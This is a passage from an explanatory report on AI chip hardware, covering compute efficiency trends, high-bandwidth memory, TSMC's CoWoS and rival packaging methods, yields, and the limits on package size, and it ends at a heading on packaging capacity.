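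Dennard scaling ended because transistors leak current even when they are off. The leakage rises exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which a transistor switches on, so operating voltages have fallen little since. New processes still save some power through better transistor designs. By TSMC's figures, a chip running at the same speed uses about a third less power at 3 nm than at 5 nm, and another 25 to 30% less at 2 nm. Together, these savings roughly double the work done per watt over five and a half years, or only about 14% a year.

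Nvidia has also let its chips use more electricity. The A100 draws up to 400 watts, the H100 up to 700 and Blackwell chips 1,000 or more. Designers can keep raising these limits as long as data centres can cool the chips and supply enough power.

The biggest gain from the H100 to Blackwell in the table came from putting more silicon in each package. A Blackwell chip has two large dies where the H100 has one. Its 8-bit speed is 2.5 times as high, so each die is only about 1.25 times as fast as the H100's. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of chips Nvidia produced outside China grew by only about 30%, but the number of dies in them roughly doubled.

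Companies can raise the computing power of each chip again by joining more dies with advanced packaging. But a chip with twice the silicon also uses twice as much wafer area, so if wafers are the bottleneck, larger packages don't increase the total supply of computing power.

Shorter number formats let the same silicon do more arithmetic. A 16-bit number can have 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Short numbers need smaller multiplying circuits, and memory can deliver more of them per second. As a rough rule, halving the length doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to 8 and then 4 gives about a fourfold gain. The move from 32 bits to 16 sometimes gave much more, because Nvidia also added circuits designed specifically for multiplying grids of numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated a tenfold speedup from that move.

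Growth from using fewer bits per number has nearly run out. Developers keep 4-bit numbers accurate enough by storing a shared scaling factor for each small block of them, but a 2-bit number can take only four values. Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further". Users who still work in 8 bits can make one more gain by moving to 4 bits.

H100-equivalents are always based on 8-bit operations, so the 2.5-fold growth excludes these gains. A lab that moves a model from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers on Blackwell chips can do up to twice as much arithmetic with the same number of H100-equivalents. Useful compute can therefore grow faster for a while than the sales figures show.

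### Performance per dollar and per watt

Performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% growth a year. It grew much faster in some periods. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and the H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, but the H100 did 17 times as much computation per dollar. That is growth of about 60% a year, partly because of one-time gains from matrix circuits and the move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

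Blackwell has stayed close to the long-run trend in computing power per dollar. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, a Hopper chip cost about $28,000 in 2024 and a GB200 chip about $37,000. Buyers got 2.5 times the 8-bit speed for 1.3 times the price, or about 1.9 times the speed per dollar, roughly two years after the H100 went on sale. At the long-run rate of improvement, buying 2.5 times as much computing power each year means spending about 1.9 times as much on chips each year.

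The trend in energy efficiency is less clear. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips gives both an improvement of about 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but doubling in 2.7 years requires a gain of only 29% a year. Other evidence in the overview supports the lower rate. The B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, a gain of about 32% a year. Watts per dollar of chips have also stayed roughly flat, so performance per watt should be improving about as fast as performance per dollar. Electricity use would then grow at about the same rate as spending on chips.

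### Why capacity for agents grew faster

In November 2026, Li found that capacity for agents had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown by a factor of 2.6, so each unit of raw compute could handle nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. Li's index also includes memory and communication between chips, and recent chips have improved in both.

Agents need a lot of memory because long tasks fill large caches. Suppose a chip has 190 GB of memory, the model's weights take up 90 GB and the cache for each conversation needs 10 GB. The chip can then hold 10 conversations. Adding 100 GB of memory raises that to 20, because the weights don't take up any more space. The chip's arithmetic speed, and so its value in H100-equivalents, doesn't change.

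Nvidia made a similar change when it moved from the B200 to the B300, which has about 100 GB more memory but nearly the same 8-bit speed. By January 2026, the B300 accounted for most of the computing power Nvidia was selling, according to Epoch AI. Faster links between chips also help by letting a rack spread one copy of a large model over many chips, which leaves more room for caches.

Even growth of 4.6 times a year is well below the roughly tenfold growth in tokens, and it may not last. Epoch AI's older hardware study found that memory capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every four years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. If memory falls behind again, capacity for agents will grow more slowly than the count of H100-equivalents. To keep up the recent pace, chip designers would need more high-bandwidth memory per chip, for a growing number of chips.

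## How does advanced packaging work, and why do AI chips need it?

For most of the chip industry's history, packaging was a cheap last step. A packager attached one die to a small carrier, wired it to the outside and sealed it. An AI chip's package is much harder to make because it holds several dies and their memory, all working as one processor. Designers moved to such packages because a factory can't print a die above a certain size, and because a processor sits idle when data reaches it too slowly.

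### The largest die a factory can print

A lithography machine exposes a wafer one rectangle at a time, projecting the pattern on a mask, also called a reticle, onto an area of at most 26 by 33 mm. An ordinary die has to fit within one exposure, so it can't be larger than 858 mm², which is known as the reticle limit. The usable area is slightly smaller, and *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* counts one reticle as about 830 mm². TSMC gives the sizes of its packages in multiples of a reticle.

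A designer whose chip has reached the reticle limit can wait for denser transistors or use more than one die. Nvidia builds its Rubin GPU from two dies at that limit, with 336 billion transistors in total, and joins them with a fast link inside the package. The link takes up some area on each die, and sending data across it uses more energy than moving data within one die.

The chip company Cerebras avoided the size limit by wiring neighbouring exposures together and selling the whole wafer as one chip. Cerebras and Groq, another chip company, planned to keep all data in SRAM on the chip. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that language models soon outgrew that memory, and both companies had to add external DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. Even a chip as large as a wafer therefore needs a good connection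 to memory outside it.

### Wide, short connections to memory

Processor speed has long grown faster than memory bandwidth. According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that typical data centre chips can perform around 300 16-bit operations in the time they take to fetch one byte from memory. If a task needs fewer operations per byte, the chip has to wait for memory.

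For each user, writing an answer takes only two operations per two-byte weight, or one per byte. The chip would therefore have to serve about 300 users at once to stay busy, even without counting their caches. With more memory bandwidth, it would need fewer users.

Bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each wire. The table compares a DDR5 module, which plugs into a server's circuit board, with a stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. The bandwidth and power figures are Ma and Patterson's rough estimates.

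| | DDR5 module | HBM4 stack |
|---|---|---|
| Data wires | 64 | 2,048 |
| Speed of each wire | 6.4 gigabits/s | 6.4 gigabits/s |
| Total bandwidth | 51 gigabytes/s | 1,638 gigabytes/s |
| Power | 12 watts | 40 watts |
| Bandwidth per watt | 4 gigabytes/s | 41 gigabytes/s |

The wires in both run at the same speed, but the HBM4 stack has 32 times as many. The first byte takes about as long to arrive from either, between 10 and 100 nanoseconds. HBM4 saves time by delivering far more bytes at once.

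A circuit board doesn't have room for that many wires. *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the spacing between contacts as about 730 micrometres for memory on a circuit board and 36 micrometres for HBM, so about 400 HBM contacts fit in the area of one circuit-board contact. Engineers can partly make up for having few wires by running each one faster, but the circuits that do this use more energy.

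Sending data farther takes more energy because a chip has to charge or discharge a wire whenever the signal on it changes, and a longer wire holds more charge. *RPU* (2026), which models the energy used by HBM, assumes that moving a bit across a memory die takes 0.2 picojoules per millimetre. Crossing the interface between the memory and the processor takes only 0.25 of the 3.44 picojoules per bit reported for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, so most of the energy is used inside the memory stack.

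Estimates of the total energy saving vary. Dayo and colleagues estimate that a connection uses about 2 picojoules per bit for HBM and 10 for memory on a circuit board, a fivefold difference. The table above implies a tenfold difference, but it covers the power of the whole module or stack, not just the connection.

Rubin has up to 288 GB of HBM4 and a peak memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second. Matching that bandwidth with DDR5 would take about 430 modules drawing more than 5 kilowatts, while HBM4 needs a little over 500 watts at the efficiency in the table. Rubin can read its entire memory in 13 milliseconds, but sending the same data over its 1,800-gigabyte-a-second link to the server's main processor would take at least 160 milliseconds.

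Some AI chips can do without such fast memory. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* describes Rubin CPX, a companion chip that Nvidia designed for processing prompts, a task usually limited by arithmetic speed. As announced, it had a conventional package and 128 GB of GDDR7, a type of graphics memory that costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM. The memory had 512 data wires, each five times as fast as those in the table, but its total bandwidth was only 2 terabytes a second, far too little for a chip that mainly generates answers.

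### How TSMC builds a CoWoS package

Rubin's eight memory stacks need more than 16,000 data wires, plus others for power and control. In a CoWoS package, these wires run through the interposer. The name describes the order of assembly: chips go onto a wafer of interposers, and the finished pieces go onto a substrate. With a silicon interposer, the main steps are:

1. TSMC etches deep, narrow holes into a silicon wafer and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias will carry power and signals vertically through the interposer. TSMC then adds several layers of copper wiring and, in many designs, capacitors that keep the voltage steady.
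2. TSMC tests the logic dies, cuts up their wafer and keeps the dies that work, which engineers call "known good dies". The memory makers test their HBM stacks before shipping them.
3. A machine places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on the interposer wafer. Heat melts tiny solder contacts, called microbumps, that join them to the wiring below. Hu and colleagues give a typical spacing of 30 to 60 micrometres between microbumps.
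4. Liquid resin fills the gaps around the microbumps and hardens. More resin then surrounds the dies and holds them in place.
5. TSMC grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper vias show through, then adds a set of larger solder bumps there.
6. A saw cuts the wafer into modules, each with its own piece of interposer.
7. TSMC or a partner solders each module to an organic substrate, a small, dense circuit board made of resin and copper. The substrate spreads the connections out until they are far enough apart for the server's circuit board. A metal ring or lid keeps the package flat, and a lid also helps to carry away heat.
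8. The finished package goes through its final tests.

An interposer normally has no transistors, so it doesn't need a leading-edge factory. TrendForce reported in July 2026 that TSMC might buy silicon interposers from UMC and Vanguard, two Taiwanese companies that run older process nodes. An interposer can also be larger than one reticle. Its wiring is coarse enough for TSMC to print it in up to four neighbouring exposures and join the wires where they meet, a method called stitching.

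Heat causes much of the difficulty in the later steps. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per degree Celsius, and an organic substrate by about 15. Suppose a module cools by 200°C after soldering. At a point 30 mm from the centre, the substrate would shrink by about 70 micrometres more than the silicon if both could move freely. The solder holds them together, so the package bends and the outer joints come under strain. Larger packages have joints farther from the centre, which makes the problem worse. *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, by Hou, Lee and colleagues at TSMC, lists warping among the main challenges and calls for "near-perfect" yield both in making the interposer and in mounting the module.

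### Silicon, organic and bridged interposers

TSMC offers three versions of CoWoS, each with a different type of interposer. The production dates below come from TSMC's product page, *CoWoS®*, and the chips come from Epoch AI's data on components used in 2024 and 2025.

| Version | Interposer | In production since | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | One piece of silicon | 2012 | Nvidia Hopper, Google TPU, AMD Instinct, Amazon Trainium |
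| CoWoS-R | Polymer with copper wiring | 2023 | None in the data |
| CoWoS-L | Resin with small silicon bridges inside | 2024 | Nvidia Blackwell |

CoWoS-S has fine wiring across the whole interposer, but large pieces of silicon are hard to make. TSMC limits this version to 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 mm². By area, a wafer could hold at most 26 interposers of that size, but fewer fit because they are rectangular and the wafer is round. Hu and colleagues explain that stitching together more than four exposures slows production considerably. Keeping the wires aligned where the exposures meet is also hard.

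The polymer interposer in CoWoS-R bends slightly, which takes some of the strain off the solder joints, but its wiring is coarser than that of the finest silicon bridges Hu and colleagues describe. The interposer's finest lines are 2 micrometres wide with 2-micrometre gaps, so 250 wires fit in each millimetre of a layer. The bridges have lines and gaps of 0.8 micrometres, so 625 wires fit in the same width.

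Designers can partly work around coarse wiring by using fewer, faster wires. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the chip company Marvell that replaces the standard 2,048 data wires with 1,024 running twice as fast. Marvell also shortened the wires from 6.5 mm to 1.5 mm by redesigning the die at the bottom of the memory stack. The design uses an organic interposer, which is cheaper than a silicon one.

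CoWoS-L puts silicon only where the wiring has to be dense, mostly along the edges where two dies meet. TSMC first builds copper posts on a temporary carrier wafer and places tested silicon bridges between them. It then fills the gaps with resin, polishes the surface flat and adds a layer of wiring. The bridges carry signals between neighbouring dies, and the posts carry power and other signals straight up from the substrate. Hu and colleagues' test package had three logic dies, eight memory stacks and more than ten bridges, on an interposer of 43 by 58 mm. The pieces of silicon in the interposer can all be small, so TSMC doesn't need stitching.

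Blackwell uses CoWoS-L to join two logic dies and eight memory stacks. Rubin has the same number of each, which suggests it needs CoWoS-L too.

### Why dies need testing before assembly

Suppose defects land at random on a wafer, with an average of *D* in each square centimetre, and a single defect is enough to ruin a die. A die with an area of *A* square centimetres then has *DA* defects on average, and the chance that it has none at all is

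$Y = e^{-DA}$

where *Y* is the yield. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an 8 cm² die, just below the reticle limit, has a yield of 45%. A 4 cm² die has a yield of 67%.

Splitting a large die in half yields more working chips only if the factory tests the halves before joining them. If a packager joined two untested 4 cm² dies, the chance that both worked would be 67% × 67%, or 45%, the same as the yield of the large die. The silicon for 100 large dies makes 200 small ones, of which about 134 work. Testing identifies the working dies, so the packager can join them into about 67 good pairs, compared with 45 good large dies. The gain is a little smaller in practice, because the link between the two halves also takes up space.

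Nvidia gives up most of this gain by keeping each die near the reticle limit and using two of them to fit more computing power into a package. Real yields can be higher than the formula's estimate because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. Epoch AI assumes that 50 to 85% of dies on advanced process nodes pass their tests, with large dies at the lower end.

Assembly adds further losses because every part of a package has to work after bonding. If a package has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and each of these ten parts has a 99% chance of working, the package yield is 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 90%.

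The packager can't normally take a failed package apart, because hardened resin surrounds the dies and their joints. If 1% of parts were faulty, 100 packages of 10 parts each would contain about 10 faulty parts, and nearly 10 packages would fail. The packager would throw away about 86 good parts with the 10 bad ones. Most of the lost value would be in memory, which made up about two thirds of the cost of AI chip components by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

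Tests before assembly have to be very thorough for even 99% of the dies that pass to be good. If a third of the 4 cm² dies are faulty and the test catches 98% of those, about 1% of the dies that pass are still bad. If the test catches only 90%, nearly 5% are bad, and about 9% of packages with two such dies would fail, before counting any problems with the memory or the solder joints.

The yield formula also helps explain the move to silicon bridges. Interposer wiring is much coarser than a processor's, so suppose it has only 0.01 defects per square centimetre. A 27 cm² silicon interposer would still have a yield of just 76%. A 3 by 18 mm bridge, a size Intel has tested in its own packages, would have a yield of 99.5%, and manufacturers could discard a faulty one before attaching it to expensive components.

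CoWoS-L was harder to make than CoWoS-S at first. Epoch AI estimates yields of 95 to 99% for CoWoS-S and assumes somewhat lower yields for CoWoS-L through 2025. Blackwell had yield problems in 2024, but a change to one of its masks had resolved them by late that year.

TSMC has since reported much better yields on larger packages. In April 2026, it announced that it was producing CoWoS packages of 5.5 reticles (TSMC, 2026). In May, a TSMC vice president said their yield was more than 98%, according to *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026). By August, yields were consistently above 98% for several customers' AI chips and as high as 99% for some, TrendForce reported from a talk by TSMC's head of packaging (*TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield*, 2026).

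A 98% yield on a ten-part package requires each part and its joints to succeed about 99.8% of the time. The yield figures are the company's own, and neither report specifies which stages they cover. If they cover the whole assembly process, packaging now wastes very little logic or memory, and improving yield further could add only 1 or 2% to chip output.

### Rival packages

ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States are the largest independent packaging companies. Both can mount dies on silicon interposers that a chip factory supplies. They also make a cheaper kind of package called fan-out, which most smartphones contain, according to SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 2*. In a fan-out package, resin surrounds the dies, and copper wiring spreads the connections over an area wider than the dies themselves. For large processors, this wiring layer serves as the interposer, much as in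 CoWoS-R. ASE calls its version FOCoS and Amkor calls its version S-SWIFT, and both companies can add silicon bridges where the wiring needs to be denser.

*Advanced Electronic Packaging Technologies* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to make a fan-out package. A packager can set the dies in resin and then build the wiring over them, but a fault in the wiring then wastes good dies. It can also build the wiring first and check it before attaching the dies. This order is usually safer for expensive AI chips, and CoWoS follows it too.

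Intel's method, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges set into cavities in the organic substrate. Intel then solders the dies directly on top. The solder bumps are close together above the bridges, where signals pass between dies, and farther apart elsewhere. In one test package the spacing ranged from 36 to 110 micrometres. EMIB uses much less silicon than a full interposer, but Huang and colleagues point out that the bridges must be positioned precisely and sit level with the surrounding surface, or some of the solder joints above them won't connect.

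The original EMIB bridges also obstruct the power supply. Power has to come up through the substrate around a bridge and then spread sideways to reach the circuits above it, losing some voltage on the way. A newer version, EMIB-T, has through-silicon vias in the bridges, so power can go straight up. Ahmad and colleagues report Intel's claim that this reduces the voltage loss by 68 to 80%. They consider EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large AI chips and expect Google to use it for its TPU v9, but they think TSMC is still ahead in building capacitors and voltage regulators into the package.

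Intel still has to show that it can make EMIB-T packages as reliably as TSMC makes CoWoS. Chang and Chao mention reports of a yield of about 90%. At that rate, each working chip would use up about 9% more logic dies and memory than at TSMC's 98%, a serious drawback while memory is scarce. DIGITIMES (2026) reported in September that lagging yields of EMIB-T substrates had led Google to consider CoWoS as a backup for a TPU due to enter mass production by the end of 2027.

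## How large can packages get, and can they replace smaller transistors?

The largest CoWoS package in production in 2026 has a 5.5-reticle interposer. TSMC plans to make a 14-reticle version in 2028, with about ten large compute dies and 20 memory stacks, and a larger one in 2029. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* also lists a 9.5-reticle version for 2027 and gives the memory for each size.

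| Year | Largest interposer | HBM stacks | Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 reticles | up to 12 | Rubin (about 4 reticles) |
| 2027 | 9.5 reticles | 12 | Rubin Ultra (first planned at 7.5 to 8) |
| 2028 | 14 reticles | 20 | possibly Feynman |
| 2029 | more than 14 reticles | up to 24 | not known |

Nvidia's package sizes come from press reports. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* gives about 4 reticles for Rubin and 3.3 for Blackwell, so Nvidia isn't yet using the largest package TSMC can make.

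Nvidia has also reportedly backed away from a bigger package. In March 2026 it showed Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, with four compute dies and a terabyte of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*. By 1 April, Taiwanese media were reporting that suppliers expected only two dies. Nystedt (2026), a financial analyst relaying the reports, wrote that the four-die design would have needed 7.5 to 8 reticles and had raised concerns about yield. In June, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* cited SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia had dropped the larger package over "manufacturing execution concerns" and that the number of memory stacks had fallen from 16 to 8. These reports are unofficial, but if they're right, Nvidia doubted that it could build a package well below TSMC's planned maximum size for 2027.

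### Square packages on round wafers

At 858 mm² per reticle, a 5.5-reticle interposer covers about 4,700 mm². If it is square, each side is 69 mm long. A 300 mm wafer has the area of 15 such squares, but only ten fit inside the circle, in rows of three, four and three. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Interposer | Area | Side of square | Number per wafer | Share of wafer used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
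| 3.3 reticles | 2,800 mm² | 53 mm | 18 | 72% |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,700 mm² | 69 mm | 10 | 67% |
| 9.5 reticles | 8,200 mm² | 90 mm | 5 | 58% |
| 14 reticles | 12,000 mm² | 110 mm | 3 | 51% |

A wafer of 5.5-reticle interposers provides 55 reticles of usable area, while a wafer of 14-reticle interposers provides 42. TSMC would therefore have to process about 31% more wafers to get the same total area from the larger interposers.

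These counts are upper limits because they ignore saw cuts and the unusable rim of the wafer. 黃 (2026), in *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積*, a Taiwanese opinion piece, says only about 45% of the wafer's area is used today. At that rate, a wafer would hold six or seven 5.5-reticle packages instead of ten.

TSMC's planned remedy is CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate), which builds the wiring layer on a rectangular panel. The first panels will be 310 mm square, with 1.36 times the area of a wafer. Sixteen square 5.5-reticle interposers fit on one, filling 79% of it. For 14-reticle interposers, the gain depends on their shape. Only four square ones fit, filling half the panel, which is no better than the share they fill on a wafer. If they measure 100 by 120 mm instead, six fit and fill 75% of the panel, while a wafer still holds three. 黃 expects panels to reduce packaging costs by about 10% and expects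 later panels to measure up to 750 by 620 mm.

Panels warp more than wafers because they are longer from corner to corner. If a flat sheet of length *L* bends evenly to a radius *r*, its middle rises by about

$h = L^2 / 8r$

Opposite corners of a 310 mm square panel are 438 mm apart, so at the same curvature the panel bows about twice as far as a 300 mm wafer. A 510 mm panel bows nearly six times as far as the wafer. Ahmad and colleagues saw "severe warpage" in a 240 mm square sample package that Intel displayed, which had an area of about 67 reticles. The packaging company ASE made wiring on a 600 mm panel but cut it into quarters so that it could assemble the packages on its existing machines.

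Glass is stiff and very flat, and its thermal expansion can match silicon's. But DIGITIMES's *TGV still faces technical barriers; CoPoS commercialization not likely until 2030* (2026) reports that manufacturers can't yet reliably make copper-filled holes through glass, and the substrate maker Ibiden expects to need until 2030 to solve this. Glass also cracks from its cut edges. Ahmad and colleagues describe 74 mm packages with a glass core that failed every test until the packaging company STATS ChipPAC coated their edges.

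The forecasts for CoPoS differ partly because they refer to different versions. TechNews' *輝達 Feynman 晶片有望搶頭香* (2026) reports that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects mass production in the second half of 2028, for packages above 9.5 reticles. It also mentions talk that Nvidia's Feynman will be the first chip to use CoPoS. That version uses glass only as a temporary carrier, which TSMC removes afterwards. DIGITIMES's date of 2030 is for glass interposers that stay in the package.

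Even 2028 looks ambitious for large volumes of panel packaging. The first demonstration tools had only just arrived at a TSMC subsidiary in June 2026 (Chen 2026, *Global suppliers race accelerates*). TSMC doesn't expect panels to replace CoWoS soon for the largest processors (Shilov 2026, *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon*).

### Stacking dies with copper bonds

Designers can also stack dies. TSMC's method, SoIC (system on integrated chips), joins them without solder. The factory starts with two insulating surfaces that have small copper pads set into them, and polishes both until they are almost perfectly flat. When it presses them together, the insulators stick, and heat then makes the copper pads expand and fuse.

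Copper bonds can sit much closer together than solder bumps. With microbumps 45 micrometres apart, a square millimetre holds about 490 connections. SoIC reached a spacing of 6 micrometres in 2025, which allows about 28,000, or 56 times as many. TrendForce reports TSMC's own figures as more than 50 times the density and five times the energy efficiency. TSMC plans to reduce the spacing to 4.5 micrometres by 2029, which would fit 1.8 times as many connections into the same area as the 6-micrometre spacing.

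A speck of dust or a slightly uneven pad can break a bond. At a conference in 2026, Applied Materials and EV Group reported a 98% yield for chains of 20 million links spaced 0.45 micrometres apart. Intel tried bonding at lower temperatures, which puts less stress on the dies, and got yields of around 60% in two of its three samples. Intel called this a lower bound because its test equipment had limits. Both experiments joined whole wafers, which is easier than placing dies one by one but bonds some good dies to bad ones. This would be very wasteful for large processors.

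AMD has sold AI chips with stacked dies since the MI300X, and *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) expects Feynman's stacking to be similar. Stacking one busy compute die on another is harder, because heat from the lower die has to escape through the upper one and power for the upper die has to come through the lower one. Tom's Hardware notes that many designs avoid the problem by using the bottom die for cache, which runs cooler.

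### Wafer-sized systems and optical links

TSMC's System-on-Wafer goes further than CoWoS by connecting dies across most of a wafer. According to SemiWiki, the SoW-P version starts with the dies and builds wiring over them, while the SoW-X version builds the wiring first and then adds the dies. Tesla's Dojo was an early wafer-sized processor with 25 dies. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), says Dojo was excellent at running image-recognition networks but a poor fit for language models, partly because it had no HBM.

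SoW-X will cover 40 reticles. The largest square that fits on a wafer is about 52 reticles, so packages can't grow much beyond that. UCLA CHIPS's *Expect a Wave of Wafer-Scale Computers* gave TSMC's target date for SoW-X as 2027, but TSMC now says 2029.

Large models still need many packages, and sending data between them over copper uses a lot of energy. Data centres already use optical fibre for longer links, usually with a plug-in module at the edge of the circuit board that turns electrical signals into light. TSMC's COUPE moves this conversion into the package, so the signal crosses much less copper. TSMC says COUPE is twice as energy-efficient as a plug-in module and has a tenth of the delay. TrendForce says it is four times as energy-efficient as copper links.

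Heat is a problem here too, because TSMC's design sends data with tiny silicon rings that each respond to one wavelength of light, and that wavelength shifts as the ring warms up. Marvell compared three positions for its own optical part, with the neighbouring processor at full power. The part warmed by less than 5°C on the organic substrate, about 20°C on a silicon bridge and about 25°C on a silicon interposer. Marvell prefers the substrate, even though the bridge and interposer allow much denser wiring to the processor.

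TechInsights' *2026 Advanced Packaging Outlook Report* predicted that optics inside packages would "go mainstream" in 2026. That was too early for the links between Nvidia's GPUs. In July, Tom's Hardware cited SemiAnalysis' view that an optical version of the GPU switch won't be fully ready for production before Nvidia's Feynman generation.

### Limits on size

A wider package produces more heat in total, but no more per square millimetre. At Blackwell's power per reticle (about 1,000 watts over 3.3 reticles), a 14-reticle package would use around 4.2 kilowatts. Stacked dies are harder to cool because a second compute die doubles the heat from the same area.

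In TSMC's tests, a 3.3-reticle package with four dummy processor dies could dissipate 1.9 to 2.3 kilowatts of heat with a normal lid and cold plate, and 2.5 to 3.0 kilowatts without the lid. TSMC then cut tiny pillars into the backs of the dies and pumped water between them, which raised the limit to 5.3 kilowatts. The package warped slightly, but the seals held in reliability tests. Microsoft etched cooling channels into a working Nvidia GPU and recorded nine possible clogs in about 4,370 observations over six months. So the method works, but a data centre with 100,000 chips would need a much lower failure rate.

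Power delivery also gets harder. At 0.8 volts, a typical voltage for a processor, delivering 4.2 kilowatts takes a current of more than 5,000 amps. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so designers want to bring power in at a higher voltage and convert it close to the dies.

Larger packages also have more parts that can fail. TSMC's current yields imply a success rate of about 99.8% per part. At that rate, a 14-reticle package with about 30 parts would have a yield of 94%, and each failed package could waste 20 stacks of scarce memory.

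The substrates underneath may run short before TSMC reaches any of these limits. A 9.5-reticle interposer needs a substrate of 120 by 150 mm, nearly four times the area of a 69 mm square. TrendForce reported that in August 2026, TSMC's head of packaging named memory and ABF substrates as bottlenecks for the next few years. ABF is the insulating film between a substrate's copper layers. Buying from several suppliers provides more substrates, but each supplier's substrates bend and expand differently, which makes assembly harder to control.

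### Can packaging replace smaller transistors?

TSMC expects the largest packages of 2029 to have 48 times as many compute transistors as a high-end package from 2024. Tom's Hardware takes the roadmap as a sign that packaging has overtaken lithography as the main source of progress. Most of the increase does come from packaging, since the number of dies rises 12-fold, from 2 to 24, while transistor density rises 4-fold.

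But the comparison starts from 7 nm dies, which were already old in 2024. For a chip that mixes logic and memory, density at 2 nm is about 1.5 times that at 5 nm, and A14, TSMC's next process, adds another 20%. Measured from a 5 nm chip, the total gain in transistors is therefore about 22 times (12 × 1.5 × 1.2). Since 12 times as much silicon is needed to achieve this, the number of transistors per wafer rises only 1.8 times.

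Tom's Hardware expects these packages to cost about ten times as much as those of the mid-2020s. At that price, transistors per dollar would rise about 2.2 times on the corrected figures, not much more than they would from density alone.

For example, cutting Nvidia's Rubin Ultra package from four dies to two roughly halved its computing power, but TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) reports that TSMC's planned wafer production stayed the same. Nvidia can put the same number of dies into twice as many packages.

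Packaging can save some leading-edge silicon by moving circuits to other dies. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that about 16% of the Rubin GPU's die area connects it to memory. Marvell says that moving most of this circuitry into the die at the bottom of the memory stack shrinks the area it takes up on the processor by about 60%. For Rubin, that would free nearly 10% of the die. Some of the saving would be lost because the bottom die would then need an advanced process too.

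The better argument for packaging is that it reduces the time chips spend waiting for data. Patel estimates that data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran one of its models across 160 GPUs, which meant that much of the data had to move between chips at the slower speeds. Suppose chips spend 40% of their time waiting for one another, and better packaging halves the wait. Each job then takes 80% as long, and the same silicon does 25% more work.

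Patel says that Blackwell outperforms Hopper by about 20 times when each user gets 100 tokens a second, on the same generation of transistors. This is good evidence that chips can improve a lot without smaller transistors, though packaging isn't the only cause, because Blackwell also has more memory bandwidth and much faster links within a rack. The size of the gain also depends on the speed at which two systems are compared. In Ibarra and colleagues' comparison, Rubin does about twice as much work per megawatt as the GB300 at up to 100 tokens a second, but 5.4 times as much at 300, a speed the GB300 can barely reach.

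If packaging and design matter this much, chip companies might be able to use older factories. Patel's interviewer suggested making new AI chips at 7 nm, the process used for Nvidia's A100. He argued that 16-bit speed had only tripled between the A100 and Blackwell, and that better design accounted for some of this. But 8-bit speed rose more, about eightfold per chip or fourfold per die, so a wafer of A100s would provide about a quarter of the 8-bit computing power of a wafer of Blackwell dies. A modern 7 nm design would do better, but nobody has shown by how much.

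Patel thinks companies might return to 7 nm if compute became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity, but he considers it unlikely. Because 7 nm dies are weaker, each model would have to be split across more chips, and more time would be lost passing data between them. The chips would also need their own memory and packaging, so making them would help only if leading-edge wafers were the main shortage.

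Huawei has had to rely on larger packages because it can't buy TSMC's newer dies. It has moved from one die to two in its Ascend chips, which raises the computing power of each package without a better process but uses twice as much silicon. Patel points out that a company's rivals can do nearly everything with packaging at 3 nm that it can do at 7 nm, as Nvidia already does with Rubin.

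## Is packaging capacity still holding back chip output?

Packaging was the main limit on AI chip output in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. TSMC has since more than tripled its CoWoS packaging capacity, and Epoch AI now considers memory the tighter limit. But in October 2026 TSMC still couldn't package as many chips as its customers wanted.

### Capacity from 2023 to 2028

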